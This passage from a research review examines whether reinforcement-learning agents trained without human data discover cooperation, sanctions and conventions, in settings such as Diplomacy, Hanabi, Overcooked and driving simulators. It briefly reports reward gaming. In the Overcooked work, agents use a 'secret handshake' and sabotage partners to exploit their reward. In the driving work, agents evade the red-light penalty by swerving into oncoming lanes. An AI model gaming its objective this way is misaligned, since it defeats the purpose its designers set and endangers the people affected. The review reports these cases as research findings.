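The random strategies contained no human data and no preference for cooperation, so these agents did find reciprocity without learning it from humans. But they needed a varied population, which the designers provided. The fixed length of the games is also a weakness. A player who knows which round is the last has no reason to cooperate in it, therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, though stronger learners might not.

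In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents learned to cooperate by playing only one another. In their game, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 5. Each agent remembers only the previous round, learns by a standard algorithm called Q-learning, and starts with estimates that favor defection in every situation. On average over 100 runs, the agents moved from constant defection to a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects if they differed. Two agents using this strategy punish a lone defection with one round of mutual defection, then return to cooperating.

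The paper also proves when such strategies are stable for these learners. If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, win-stay, lose-shift requires a discount factor δ > c/(b − c), which is 0.25 in this game. Grim trigger requires only δ > c/b, or 0.2, but it becomes unstable when agents are very patient and rarely experiment. Tit-for-tat is never stable, because a patient agent with a tit-for-tat partner does best by always cooperating and so stops retaliating.

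These results seem to conflict with those of Foerster and Weis, whose agents defected when they learned only from one another with an ordinary learning rule. The payoffs explain at least part of the difference. In their version of the dilemma, c is 1 and b is 2, so win-stay, lose-shift could sustain cooperation only with a discount factor above 1, which is impossible. A lone defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in the next round, and the later point counts for less. Defection also comes out ahead when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, because a defector gets 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3. The forgiving strategy that Geng's agents learned works only when the later loss, after discounting, outweighs the immediate gain from defecting.

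Geng and colleagues also studied a Stag Hunt in which the agents began by defecting, and found that chance affected whether they learned to cooperate. When each update used a small sample of games, random fluctuations soon led the agents to cooperate, but with large samples they kept defecting. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes pairs of Q-learners that end in high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on their learning rate and discount factor.

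Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In another of Geng and colleagues' games, several agents share a resource that deteriorates when members defect and recovers only if all of them cooperate. As the group grows, each member has less influence on the resource. According to their formula, with the values used in their simulation, full cooperation is stable in groups of three or four, but not five.

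### Learning norms from public sanctions

Human institutions often cover thousands of people, most of whom never meet, so they need punishment or reputation that extends beyond pairs of people. According to *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), most systems that combine punishment with deep reinforcement learning still rely on punishment rules that come from outside the agents. For example, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, gave their agents a component for recognising defection and a formula that makes punishment harsher for more serious defection.

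Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left more for the agents to work out. In one of their games, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so everyone would benefit from a single crop. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and the agents prefer different crops, because half get double reward from red berries and half from green. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who has been planting and which colour they planted.

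Agents can also zap one another. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts costs the target 10 points and removes it for another 25 steps. Norms form through a loop:

1. Whenever another agent is within range, an agent either zaps it, which counts as disapproval, or does not, which counts as approval.
2. All agents receive a record of every such decision, including what the deciding agent saw just beforehand.
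3. From this record, each agent trains a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent now sees.
4. An agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not.
5. Being zapped is costly, so agents learn to avoid whatever the group tends to punish.

At first the zaps are mostly random or part of the competition for berries. If grey agents happen to get zapped slightly more than others, the classifiers learn the pattern, the bonus strengthens it, and eating without planting becomes an offence.

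In 20 runs with agents of this kind, the most common berry came to cover more than half of the field on average. The agents earned more total reward, excluding the bonus, than ordinary learners in the same world, even after subtracting the reward they lost by being zapped. They did not zap less often, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they zapped and when. They also earned higher rewards in ten runs of a second game, in which agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

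Some populations settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to approve of blue, and the agents keep enforcing it. This simulates Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilize cooperation or "anything else". The norm worked, but a field of red or green berries would have given half the agents twice as much per berry and the other half no less.

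The bonus makes the experiment hard to interpret. It rewards agents for punishing in line with the group, so the designers solved the second-order free-rider problem before training began. Vinitsky and colleagues defend the bonus by citing evidence that people are also intrinsically motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of. If that is right, the bonus stands in for a motivation that people bring to social life, and an agent without it faces a harder task than a human child does. But because agents received the bonus, the experiment cannot show that rewards from the world alone would produce group punishment.

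Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves still did better than ordinary learners, though not as well as agents with the public record. The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because when training continued, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. The classifiers may have lost the ability to recognise an offence once agents stopped committing it and there were no new examples to learn from.

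Evidence from language models is mixed on whether punishment increases cooperation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning from collective rewards. In a public goods game, where members choose how much of their money to put into a shared pot, the model's contributions rose to 81% and then fell to 31% as training continued. With a punishment stage, they stayed between 94% and 97%. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a punishment stage did not increase cooperation in models of any size tested, although it does in people. Neither result tests learning from scratch, because these models had already learned from human writing, which contains many examples of punishment and the reasons for it.

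### Found or supplied?

| Experiment | What the designers supplied | What emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | A beam that removes rivals, with no reward for using it | Aggression where apples were scarce |
| Foerster and colleagues | Memory of one round, the partner's exact policy, a rule for influencing its learning | Mostly tit-for-tat |
| Weis and colleagues | Memory of the whole game, random opponents, no labels to identify them | Extortion, then cooperation |
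| Geng and colleagues, repeated game | Memory of one round, a constant partner, generous gains from cooperation | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| Geng and colleagues, reputation game | Reputations, a rule for assigning them, automatic defection against agents with a bad one | Cooperation with agents in good standing |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A zapping beam, colours that show recent behaviour, a public record, a bonus for punishing with the group | Shared targets for punishment, a dominant crop |

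Designers always have to supply something, and not everything in the middle column weakens the evidence that agents learned to reciprocate or sanction on their own. Memory, lasting relationships and the ability to hurt others were conditions that human societies faced too. But a bonus for punishing with the group, or an automatic refusal to help agents with a bad reputation, builds in part of the behavior the agents were supposed to learn.

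By this standard, learners can find reciprocity between pairs from scratch. Geng and colleagues' agents needed only a memory, a constant partner and a game that made cooperation worthwhile. Weis and colleagues' agents learned it in a game less favorable to cooperation once they had varied opponents. The result is not reliable, since modest changes to the payoffs or the training lead back to defection. The evidence that learners can find group sanctioning from scratch is much weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned what to punish, but their designers had given them the motive to punish at all. In Gathering, agents had a weapon but no such motive, and they used it against competitors.

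Some theorists expect the step from pairs to groups to follow naturally. Diau (2025), in *Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society*, proposes that agents who can recognise partners, remember past dealings and compare what they give with what they get back will first reciprocate in pairs, then develop shared expectations, and finally turn these into institutions such as money. Diau's evidence includes the !Kung San of southern Africa, who marginalise people who persistently fail to share food. The paper reports no experiments, and in its planned simulation of the final stage, programmers add institutions to the environment as fixed rules. Such a simulation could show how agents adapt to institutions but not how institutions emerge.

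## What happens when game-playing agents trained without human data meet human conventions?

Agents that learn to cooperate with one another may still be poor partners for people, who already have their own conventions. Researchers have tested this mainly in games, where they can measure how much a mismatch lowers the score.

### Why self-play is enough in two-player contests

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose that such a game has two equilibria. In one, A plays a and B plays b, and in the other they play a′ and b′. If u(a, b) is A's payoff, then

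u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b)

The first and third steps hold because A cannot gain by departing alone from either equilibrium. The second and fourth hold because B, who wants A's payoff to be low, cannot gain by departing alone either. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs in it are equal. An agent that learned one equilibrium therefore loses nothing by meeting an opponent who learned the other. As Lerer and Peysakhovich explain, if self-play converges fully in such a game, it produces a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

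When players need to coordinate, as drivers do, B no longer wants A's payoff to be low, so the second and fourth steps fail. Self-play then prepares an agent to play with its training partners but doesn't guarantee that it will play well with anyone else.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's attack, even another player's, but the support only counts if it matches the attacker's order exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to guess from each other's moves what the others will do. The game is zero-sum, but two players can gain together at the expense of a third, so the argument for two-player games does not apply.

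Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders, too many to compare, so a neural network proposes a few plausible ones for each player. DORA tries small changes to these, such as new orders for the units around one location, and adds any that would improve a player's prospects. It then calculates an approximate equilibrium among the candidates and trains its networks on the result.

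In a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played five strong humans, including the top-ranked player on a popular website. It scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after the researchers corrected for luck. None of the five had a winning record against it, but an agent trained specifically to exploit DORA won at least 86% of their games, so DORA had not fully converged.

In the seven-player game, a player's score depends on the square of the number of supply centres it holds. If one player holds 10 and four others hold 6 each, the leader scores 10²/(10² + 4 × 6²) = 100/244, or 41%. Equally good players would average one seventh, about 14.3%. The researchers placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead.

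| Single agent | Its six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent that began from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Agent that began from human play | 0.5% |
| Agent that began from human play | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent that began from human play | 2.2% |

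A lone DORA scored 11.0% among SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORAs. If DORA were just the weaker player, SearchBot should have done well among the DORAs. Each agent did badly as the outsider, which suggests that the two play by incompatible conventions.

The two DORAs were trained by the same method and differed only in their random starting point. If one were the better player, it should have scored above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, when playing six copies of the other, but both scored far below that. This is the study's clearest evidence that self-play can settle on incompatible ways of playing, although it comes from only two runs. DORA's skill carried over to some extent, since it scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent trained to imitate human moves.

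The 36.3% is harder to interpret, because the winning agent started from human play and kept drawing its candidate moves from a fixed model of human players during its training games. The researchers also stopped its training early. When they continued, its score against SearchBot fell to 28.4%. A similar agent whose candidate moves could change as it learned scored 20.5%, then 18.6% after more training. More reinforcement learning thus made these agents worse at playing among human-like opponents. The newer neural network does not explain the high score, since SearchBot rebuilt with the same type of network scored 13.9% against the original.

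Most of the opponents in this study were models of people. DORA played against humans only in the two-player variant, where it did not need to coordinate.

### Steering self-play with a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich had already proposed a way to steer self-play towards a convention that a group already follows. In their method, observationally augmented self-play, an agent trains in simulation but also receives a small sample of the group's behaviour, recorded as pairs of a situation s and the action a that someone took in it. Training maximises

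expected reward + λ Σ log π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent's policy assigns to the observed action, the sum runs over the sample, and λ sets how much the sample counts. The second term favours policies that make the group's behaviour likely.

The paper also analyzes a simpler learning rule, in games where a convention becomes more attractive the more closely one's partner follows it. It proves that learners who start with the observed actions in their policies reach the group's convention from every starting point that would have led there anyway, and that some observations let them reach it from additional starting points.

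The researchers tested the method in three games. In the grid town, 20 observations were enough to pick the group's side of the road. The language game had 6,840 possible codes, and speakers and listeners that had trained separately could not communicate. A new speaker could learn the code by imitation alone, since it only had to match three landmarks with three symbols. A new listener also had to learn how to move around, and imitation alone failed badly. When the listener trained on rewards as well, fairly few observations were enough.

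In the Stag Hunt, agents that learned from rewards alone never learned to hunt together. Agents given a moderate number of observations of hunters often learned to hunt, and when paired with a hunter they earned more than agents that had trained together in the usual way. The observations therefore led agents to a better convention, rather than only helping them choose between equally good ones. Human records might likewise preserve both arbitrary details and good solutions that learners could find in principle but rarely do.

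In all three games, however, the group that the new agent joined consisted of other artificial agents.

### Staying close to human play

With more data, researchers can train a model that predicts how people would act in any situation and penalise an agent for straying from it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, did this by having the agent maximise

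u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where u(π) is the expected reward, π is the agent's policy and τ is the human model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the agent favours moves that the model considers unlikely. If the value Q(a) of each move is fixed, the best compromise is to choose each move with a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.05 more. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. If the moves are equally good, the agent chooses them in the same proportions as people do, however small λ is. The penalty can therefore make the agent follow human habits when moves are equally good, without forcing it to copy mistakes that substantially lower its reward. In chess, for example,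 Jacob and colleagues added a search of this kind to a model of players rated about 1900. The combination played better than the model alone and predicted such players' moves slightly more accurately, at 54.3% compared with 53.2%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built this penalty into self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Each player's λ varies in the training games, so players sometimes stay close to human habits and sometimes depart from them when doing so improves their expected result. Their agent, Diplodocus, uses a small λ for its own moves but expects other players to behave more like people. One version, Diplodocus-High, became much stronger during training while still predicting human moves well. Agents trained without the penalty drifted away from human play, even when they started from it.

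The researchers then ran 200 games, each with one agent and six people. All players were anonymous, and the 62 people who took part ranged from beginners to experts. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% on average. DORA scored 13%, close to the 14.3% of an average player, and ranked 32nd of the 43 people and agents who played at least five games. An agent trained without human data could therefore compete with people of mixed ability, but it did not come close to dominating them as it had dominated the two-player variant.

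The tournament does not show that the penalty is the best way to use human data. BRBot, an agent trained to do as well as possible against a model that imitates people, scored 23%. Each agent played only 50 games, so the difference in score between BRBot and Diplodocus could be due to chance.

Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which, and all of them rated DORA poorly. One thought it misjudged people's likely moves and did not allow for vindictiveness. As Turkey, for example, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another complained that it attacked too many players at once, without accounting for how this would turn them against it. DORA had trained only with copies of itself, so its training never exposed it to people who retaliate even when another move would serve them better. The experts also criticised its openings and tactics,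 so unfamiliar conventions may not explain all of its weaknesses. However, their judgements of other agents differed widely. One called the other version of Diplodocus exceptional, and another called it very weak.

### Hanabi: conventions that grow from literal meaning

The strongest evidence that agents don't need human data comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner the colour or rank of cards. A perfect score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. Agents trained by self-play have averaged 24.61 when playing with copies of themselves, but they often fail with partners that were trained separately.

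In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained models of human players, called human proxies, on 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live. They then paired these proxies with agents trained in different ways.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Mean score with human proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
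| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to a model that imitates people | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| The same, with the full data | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| Another human proxy | 101,096 | 22.76 |

Other-Play, which prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels, helped only a little. Its median score of 19 suggests that many games went well while others ended in 0. Agents trained by the same method may work more easily with one another than with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested Other-Play in another game, Yokai, and found that agents with different programming details coordinated no worse than agents that differed only in random seed. It did not test the agents with people.

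Off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, came within two points of the human proxies. It trains a series of agents. The first takes hints literally, as if a partner who acts at random had given them. The second interprets hints as if the first agent had given them, and each later agent does the same with the agent before it. An agent that takes hints literally still has reason to point out useful cards, so the next agent can infer that a card its partner mentions is probably useful. In ordinary self-play, a hint about red could come to mean "discard your oldest card", and agents that trained together would do well with that code. The literal meaning of a hint breaks the symmetry between possible codes, so the agents do not have to guess among K equal conventions.

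Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared these agents' habits with those of people. They used the hints and visible cards to calculate how likely each play was to fail if hints meant only what they literally say, then subtracted the actual failure rate to get what they called the convention gap. When the fifth agent in the series played a card straight after a hint about its colour, the risk of failure based on the hints' literal meaning was 41.1%, but only 0.8% of such plays failed, a gap of 40.3 percentage points. The gap for people was 40.9 points. Both had apparently settled on the rule that a colour hint means "play this card", although the agents had never seen a human game. The gap is indirect evidence of a convention, because a partner who just hints at playable cards would also produce a gap.

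The agents did not learn a human technique called the finesse, in which a player hints at one card to get their partner to play a different one. In 193 cases, people played a card they had no hint about, right after a colour hint about another card. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. The fifth agent rarely made such plays and gained little from hints when it did.

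Players on hanab.live learn the finesse from a published system, but agents trained by another method might find it without human help. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to represent such hints at all, so these agents may have missed the finesse because of how they were trained, not because it is an arbitrary detail that only the human record preserves. The agents evidently did not need it, since the fifth averaged 24.16 when playing with copies of itself, while the human games averaged 18.52.

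The Hanabi results therefore give some support to the idea that learners can recover more than the thesis allows, if signals start with a literal meaning. The test is narrow, however, because the partners were again models of people, and the games behind those models all drew on the same published system. Written descriptions of conventions can also help. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that Dizdarević and colleagues tested in 2025, averaged 5.43 points when its instructions described only the state of the game and 9.91 when they also described the players' conventions.

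### Learning a stranger's convention during the game

Another way to prepare an agent to work with people is to train it with many kinds of partners, so that it learns to adapt. Researchers often test this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has only received onions from the right and may not react properly when a person brings them from the left.

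To produce varied partners, the researchers rewarded each new pair of agents for playing well together and badly with earlier pairs. Agents could exploit this by putting a plate in an odd place at the start, as a secret handshake, and sabotaging the game if their partner did not respond. The researchers prevented this by starting some games from positions reached by mixing moves with old and new partners, so an agent could not tell from the position whether to cooperate. An agent then trained on the whole collection of conventions worked better with real users than one trained by ordinary self-play, and scored above human level.

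In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. The partners, trained separately by self-play, still formed different conventions. In one ring-shaped kitchen, for instance, some tended to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. The new agent trained with several of these partners, including early and half-trained versions, and learned to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what the partner does.

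In a test with 73 people and two kitchens, this agent had the highest average score of the six agents compared, although it had never trained in either kitchen. Participants also rated it the most adaptable. None of the six had learned from human play, so the experiment does not show whether human data would have helped further.

These results are compatible with the relabelling argument, because the agent gets the missing information from its partner's behaviour during the game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes a more direct source. Agents observe what their partner is paying attention to and use this to settle on the same option, which can break a tie even between agents with no shared history.

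Learning from a partner during a game works best where mistakes do little harm. In Overcooked, a cook who guesses wrong usually loses a few seconds and sees what the other cook does. In Hanabi, three mistakes reduce the score to zero, and Dizdarević and colleagues found that an agent trained with 144 saved versions of other agents averaged only 14.01 points with the human proxies.

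## Which traffic rules does self-play find, and how much human data supplies the rest?

Unlike Hanabi and Overcooked, road traffic has laws as well as conventions. Its purpose is also easy to state, since nearly everyone wants to arrive without crashing. Driving is therefore the closest available test of the thesis that learners can find the core of an institution but not its details. Crashes are harmful under any traffic code, but drivers need a particular code to know who goes first at a junction or what a red light means.

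### Driving without human examples

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained driving agents in a simulator called Gigaflow. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Up to 150 road users share each simulated world, and a single neural network controls them all. They start at random places on one of eight maps and head for random destinations. The network never trains on recordings of human driving.

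Agents learned some forms of coordination that nobody had rewarded directly. They took turns where two lanes became one, cleared gridlock and got through busy junctions that had no signals. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After 10⁸ training steps, each a single decision by a single agent, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After 10¹⁰ steps, those in the farthest lane merged only some of the time, and after 10¹¹ steps, all the agents got through reliably.

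The finished agent beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and its fault. In a simulation full of copies of itself, all set to put safety first, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

These results do not show how safely the network would drive among people. In the long simulation, every other driver ran the same network. Two of the benchmarks used scenes from recordings of real traffic, but the other cars in them followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed mainly from its distance to the car ahead. In Waymax, for example, these cars kept to paths people had driven but did not make decisions as people would.

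### Traffic law in the reward

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward function minimalistic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in it. The main ones are:

| Reward or penalty | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | The driver's own aim |
| Colliding | The main hazard that traffic rules exist to prevent |
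| Harsh acceleration or jerk | Comfort |
| Driving in the middle of the lane | Custom, based on lanes drawn on the map |
| Facing the way the lane runs | Traffic law, including the side of the road |
| Running a red light | Traffic law |
| Running a stop sign | Traffic law |

An agent learns to stop at red lights because the designers penalize running them. It would learn to stop at green lights just as readily if the designers penalized running those instead, so the experiment cannot show that self-play discovers what traffic lights mean.

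The lane terms similarly determine which side of the road agents drive on. Gigaflow randomly reflects its maps during training, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. To do well, an agent therefore has to follow the lanes it is given instead of always keeping to one side. This probably helped Gigaflow on the nuPlan benchmark, which includes recordings from places with both left-hand and right-hand traffic.

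The designers also varied the weight of each term from agent to agent, so some agents drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Because agents could not see one another's weights, they had to cope with drivers who might break the rules. But the penalties came from the simulator, not from other drivers, so obeying a red light in Gigaflow is not evidence that agents can create and enforce a norm among themselves.

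### Junctions in Tartu

The simulated cars in Tartu show what can happen when a traffic rule carries no reward. Sisask and colleagues modelled their rewards on Gigaflow's and kept the penalty for running red lights, but they set no reward or penalty for stop lines, which mark where a driver on a side road must give way. They believed Gigaflow had done the same, though they found its paper inconsistent about this. They also left them out of the rewards because their map uses one kind of line for both stop signs and yield signs, and they did not want cars to halt when nothing was coming.

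When two cars approach a crossing at the same time, one has to go first and the other has to wait. Either order works, so there are two equilibria, and a stop line lets drivers choose between them without negotiating. The agents could see the lines, so even without a reward for obeying them, they could have learned to treat a line as a sign that the driver behind it waits, or as a sign that the driver behind it goes first.

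The researchers built 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases, although the stop line gave it priority. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one scenario. In that one, the side-road car gave way, as it should have done when it could see the line.

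The agents had found a way to decide who went first, perhaps by speed or distance, without finding the priority rule. The 59% is not evidence that they followed an opposite rule, because if they had, hiding the lines would have changed many more outcomes.

Self-play might still be able to give stop lines a meaning. The result comes from one network, about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, with 57 simulated years of experience. The same network also drove both cars in each test. If two copies can already tell from each other's movements who will go first, they have little use for a painted line. The line might matter more among drivers who are harder to predict.

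Stop signs in CARLA, the third benchmark, show the difference between a rule's purpose and its wording more clearly. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations by their agents. In 62% of them, there was no other car at the junction that the agent had to deal with. In 24%, the agent did stop for another car, but before or after the place where the law required it to. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Most of the violations therefore did no harm in the simulation, but the last group defeated the purpose of the sign.

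The agent also treated pedestrians inconsistently. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, it yielded in 85% of cases, usually by driving across behind them. It stopped in front of the crosswalk in only 14% of cases, and in 15% it drove across ahead of the pedestrian. Avoiding someone who is walking takes much the same skill as avoiding a car, while someone waiting at the kerb is not in the way. The simulated pedestrians also followed fixed paths during training, so agents could not learn that slowing down lets a person cross.

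The agents did much better at turning from the correct lane. In 128 scenarios that began in the wrong lane, they changed lanes before the turn in all but one. The designers had probably supplied most of this legal rule, because agents earned rewards for reaching a series of waypoints that a program placed along the map's legal lane connections.

Agents did not always follow a rule even when it was written into the reward. In the simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and agents are penalised for crossing it. Some learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and passing beside the line. This detour accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations examined in CARLA. Most of the others arose because CARLA also penalises cars that have crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

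The designers could close this loophole with an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. Stop lines are harder to handle because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to determine whether a car gave way at one, so they cannot easily reward giving way. They suggest combining self-play with human data, since people can demonstrate a rule that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

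### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried this combination with a much simpler reward. An agent gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward does not include terms for lanes, comfort or traffic law. They call their method spiced self-play because it adds a small amount of human driving data to a large amount of simulation.

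They first trained a network to predict what human drivers would do, using short recordings of people driving Waymo's cars. The smallest useful sample contained 200 recordings of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. They then froze this network, which they call the anchor, and trained a new agent by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The agent's training minimises

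reinforcement learning loss + λ × average of D(τ ‖ π)

Here π is the agent's policy, τ is the anchor's prediction and λ is 0.075. The average runs over the situations that the agent itself reaches, not just those in the recordings. In each situation,

D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) ln [τ(a)/π(a)]

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Suppose the anchor predicts that people at a certain junction would wait 90% of the time and go 10% of the time. If the agent does the same, D is 0. If it waits half the time, D is about 0.37, and if it waits only 1% of the time, D is about 3.8. The human-regularised search for Diplomacy and chess used D(π ‖ τ) instead. The version here grows when an agent rarely does what people often do.

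The researchers tested each agent in 10,000 recorded scenes that it had not seen in training. Everyone else in a scene moved exactly as they had in the recording. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it. The imitation model in the comparison learned from human recordings without self-play.

| Training | Human demonstrations | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Trips completed without either |
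|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

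Adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7% of scenes. The imitation model, trained on 2,500 times as much human driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The half-hour could not have produced this result alone, since the anchor, which was trained only on that data, completed just 37% of its trips without colliding or leaving the road. The finding bears on Sutton's bitter lesson because computation replaced nearly all of the human demonstrations, though the remaining half-hour still helped.

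The last column of the table shows that half an hour of human driving barely changed the share of successful trips, because agents left the road more often. The recordings may be partly responsible. When the researchers rounded recorded human actions to the nearest move the simulator allowed and replayed them, about 1.2% of those drives also left the road. However, the remaining collisions were milder. Under self-play alone, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the agent's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for a spiced agent.

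Ten minutes of data was too little. At-fault collisions fell, but the total collision rate rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, so other vehicles must have been running into the agent more often. Some of these crashes may be artefacts of the test, because a recorded driver who had a clear road will keep going even if a simulated car has slowed down ahead, and will hit it from behind.

This also limits what the better results show, because the test measures whether an agent can fit in around people who ignore it, not whether it can negotiate with them. Cornelisse and colleagues found that agents trained directly against recorded traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with that traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. An agent can therefore do very well in the test and still drive worse among drivers who react.

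Spiced self-play has a smaller advantage over imitation in harder scenes. In the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed, self-play alone caused collisions 4.9% of the time. Spiced self-play with 30 minutes of data reduced this to 2.6%, compared with 2.7% for the imitation model trained on 52 days of data.

### What did the human data supply?

Agents trained by self-play alone drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, finishing a scene in 38 steps on average. The spiced agents took 64 steps, kept more distance, avoided cutting in and yielded more at junctions. The largest correction was to the pace of driving, with the average error in position along the route, relative to the recorded drivers, falling from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, while the sideways error fell from 2.4 to 1.3 metres.

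Convention explains only part of the difference between the agents and human drivers. The agents hurried partly because their training discounted later rewards, whereas people usually want to arrive on time, not as soon as physically possible. A reward that reflected this preference might have slowed the agents down without human demonstrations. Human data can therefore compensate for a reward that misrepresents what drivers want, as well as supply customs that no reward could reveal.

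The experiment provides even less evidence about traffic law. The agents could observe lanes, road markings, road edges and other road users, but not traffic lights or signs. So half an hour of driving could not have taught them to stop at a red light, though it may have taught them something about how people share a junction.

The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the human data. The maps, starting positions and destinations in the self-play simulation came from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes. A car that starts in the right-hand lane and has to reach a point further along it already has a strong hint about which side to use. With only ten scenes, agents caused collisions about 14% of the time even with the 30-minute anchor, compared with 0.7% when they had 50,000. Scene data is easier to collect than demonstrations, but it still comes from observing people.

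### Would more self-play be enough?

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer self-play without human data makes agents compatible with other drivers. It trained agents for 10¹¹ steps and measured their collisions at intervals. Agents trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among agents like themselves. They caused about ten times as many among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and that rate did not steadily improve with training. The gap was even larger for agents trained with a more complex reward, which included terms for comfort and lane position.

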